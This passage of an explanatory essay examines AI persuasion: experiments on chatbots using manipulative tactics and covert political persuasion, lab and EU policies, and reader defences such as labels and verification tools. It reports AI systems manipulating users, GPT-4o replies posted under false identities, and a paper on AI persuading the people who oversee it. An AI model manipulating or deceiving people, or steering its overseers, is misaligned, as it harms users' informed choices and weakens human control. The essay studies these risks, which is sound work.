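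Among the individual tactics, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the AI's direction, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

These results suggest that a company could remove most of the manipulative tactics from a chatbot's political conversations and the chatbot would still be persuasive. They don't show that manipulation is useless. The second group's AI also manipulated people sometimes, so the experiment compares more manipulation with less, and a small real difference can fail to reach statistical significance.

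### How laboratories and the law treat persuasion

The leading AI laboratories have handled the risk of persuasion differently. OpenAI used to track persuasion as a category of serious risk in its Preparedness Framework. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, notes that the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for political persuasion through text. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. According to Kong, Anthropic tries to prevent people from using its models to write persuasive content for harmful purposes.

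Google released some results from Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 3 Pro in the model's public description and in a report under the safety framework, but the figures on how often the model used manipulative tactics came out only in the later paper. The evaluation covers only cases where the model manipulates someone in a conversation, not cases where people use a model to write misleading material for others to read, which is how someone would misuse an argumentative summary.

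Written policies don't guarantee that models will follow them. Kowal and colleagues found that models' attempts to persuade on harmful topics clearly broke the published rules of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It is hard to say whether that rule covers a summary that slants the evidence by selecting among true findings. Such a summary can leave readers less able to make an informed decision, but each sentence in it is accurate, and the harm from any one summary is usually small.

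### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that controls a popular chatbot could also covertly influence its users' views. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed quickly, but they might miss a subtler attempt.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Participants first spent four weeks getting familiar with a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary version had one openly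 persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

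The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert attempt, partly because many people in the covert group never heard an argument. After five weeks, only a third had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics news story to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%.

We can roughly break down the tenfold gap using the published estimates. Counting only people who heard the assigned argument because of the covert instructions doubles the effect to 0.068. The equivalent figure was 0.14 among people whose conversations had given the AI a chance to raise the argument in the day before the final survey, so the effect fading over time may account for another factor of two. The remaining factor of about 2.6 (0.36/0.14) could reflect the difference between a passing remark and a sustained argument. The last two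 factors are uncertain because the researchers didn't randomly assign when people had these conversations.

Even though the chatbot was restrained, users were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Arguing more often or more forcefully would presumably have made these reactions stronger.

Velez and colleagues note that a real campaign might achieve less than their chatbot did, because they paid people to use it and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that also trained a model to persuade might achieve more. They add that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

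The bottleneck they found, getting an opening to raise the subject, matters much less for argumentative summaries. Their chatbot had to wait for an opening in about 92,000 conversations, and raised basic income in only 3.4% of them. A council member who asks an assistant to summarise the evidence on speed limits has already chosen the subject and wants to read about it. This is closer to the open conversation than to the covert remarks, except that the reader may believe the summary is neutral. Nobody has run the same experiment with summaries that people request.

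### Large effects in studies, small ones in the world

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that but lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied kept texting with the chatbot for an hour or more.

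Of 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply to a chatbot and 170 to 340 would stay for a long exchange. Even if each long exchange worked as well as Velez and colleagues' open conversation, which had a 21-point effect, the chatbot would win over only 36 to 71 people.

The election results are weaker evidence because many things decide an election, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect. An AI-generated video advertisement is also quite different from the long text conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest with expert persuaders.

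Simon (2026) had made a similar case in September in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon accepts that AI can change minds but thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but the total cost is still far above the near-zero cost of generating the text.

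Foreign influence campaigns also have trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many operations got no replies from anyone else, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

But OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. Investigators can also only count the operations they find, which are probably clumsier than the ones they miss.

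Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that real-world effects look smaller than experimental ones, but gives a reason to think that experiments can also understate what AI can do. OpenAI had people rate arguments GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum ChangeMyView, and its arguments ranked around the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich covertly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum itself, the accounts did better than about 98% of users at changing people's minds. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, and ethical rules normally prevent researchers from testing this kind of deception.

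The comparison is loose because the first figure measures perceived persuasiveness and the second measures declared changes of mind. People also visit that forum to hear opposing views, so the researchers didn't have to compete for attention. The result fits Simon's argument about attention, but it also shows that a persuader can find places where people are already listening.

In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon become much more persuasive than any human. Some misuse also needs to reach only a few people. *Persuasion Undermining Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) considers AI that influences the people who develop, oversee or govern AI systems. Many of these people read AI-written text as part of their jobs, so low response rates from voters don't make this risk less worrying. The paper's survey of selected researchers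 found little agreement about which scenarios were most dangerous, partly because the researchers disagreed about how effective AI persuasion is.

### Defences for readers

Labelling AI-written text is the simplest defence, but it can make the text more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against people's opinions on matters such as the best time of day to exercise. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who believed they were talking to a person. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were also more receptive to the other side's political messages, and more willing to share them, when they thought an AI had written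 them.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their side made the correction less effective. A malicious group could use such warnings to discredit accurate sources.

A more useful label would list who asked for the summary, which side it argues and how its author chose the evidence. In the example of the ten towns, that information would lower a careful reader's estimate from 91% to 61%.

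Readers can also check claims for themselves if checking is easy. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a Penn State experiment in which 477 people put a question to an AI health assistant that gave wrong answers. One was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers also compared four ways of encouraging people to check:

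- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people had to click before continuing
- a button that they could click if they wanted to
- no option at all

Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who just saw the icon. Nearly half of participants clicked when they had the option, so an optional tool leaves more than half of its users unprotected. It may also help the others less than it seems to, because people who were already suspicious were probably more likely to click. Requiring the click avoids that problem, but people who have to click on every answer may soon stop reading what the button shows them.

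These tools check whether evidence supports a claim, so they would pass the summary with five successes. Catching that summary requires either a tool that lists the relevant findings it left out of the file, or a second summary that argues the other side. Velez and colleagues suggest a similar check on chatbots, in which independent auditors regularly send the same prompts and look for answers that have become more political. Auditors could also check summaries by giving an assistant the same file many times and counting how often each finding appears. This would expose a slant in a public service that thousands of people use, but auditors can't test a model that a propagandist runs in private.
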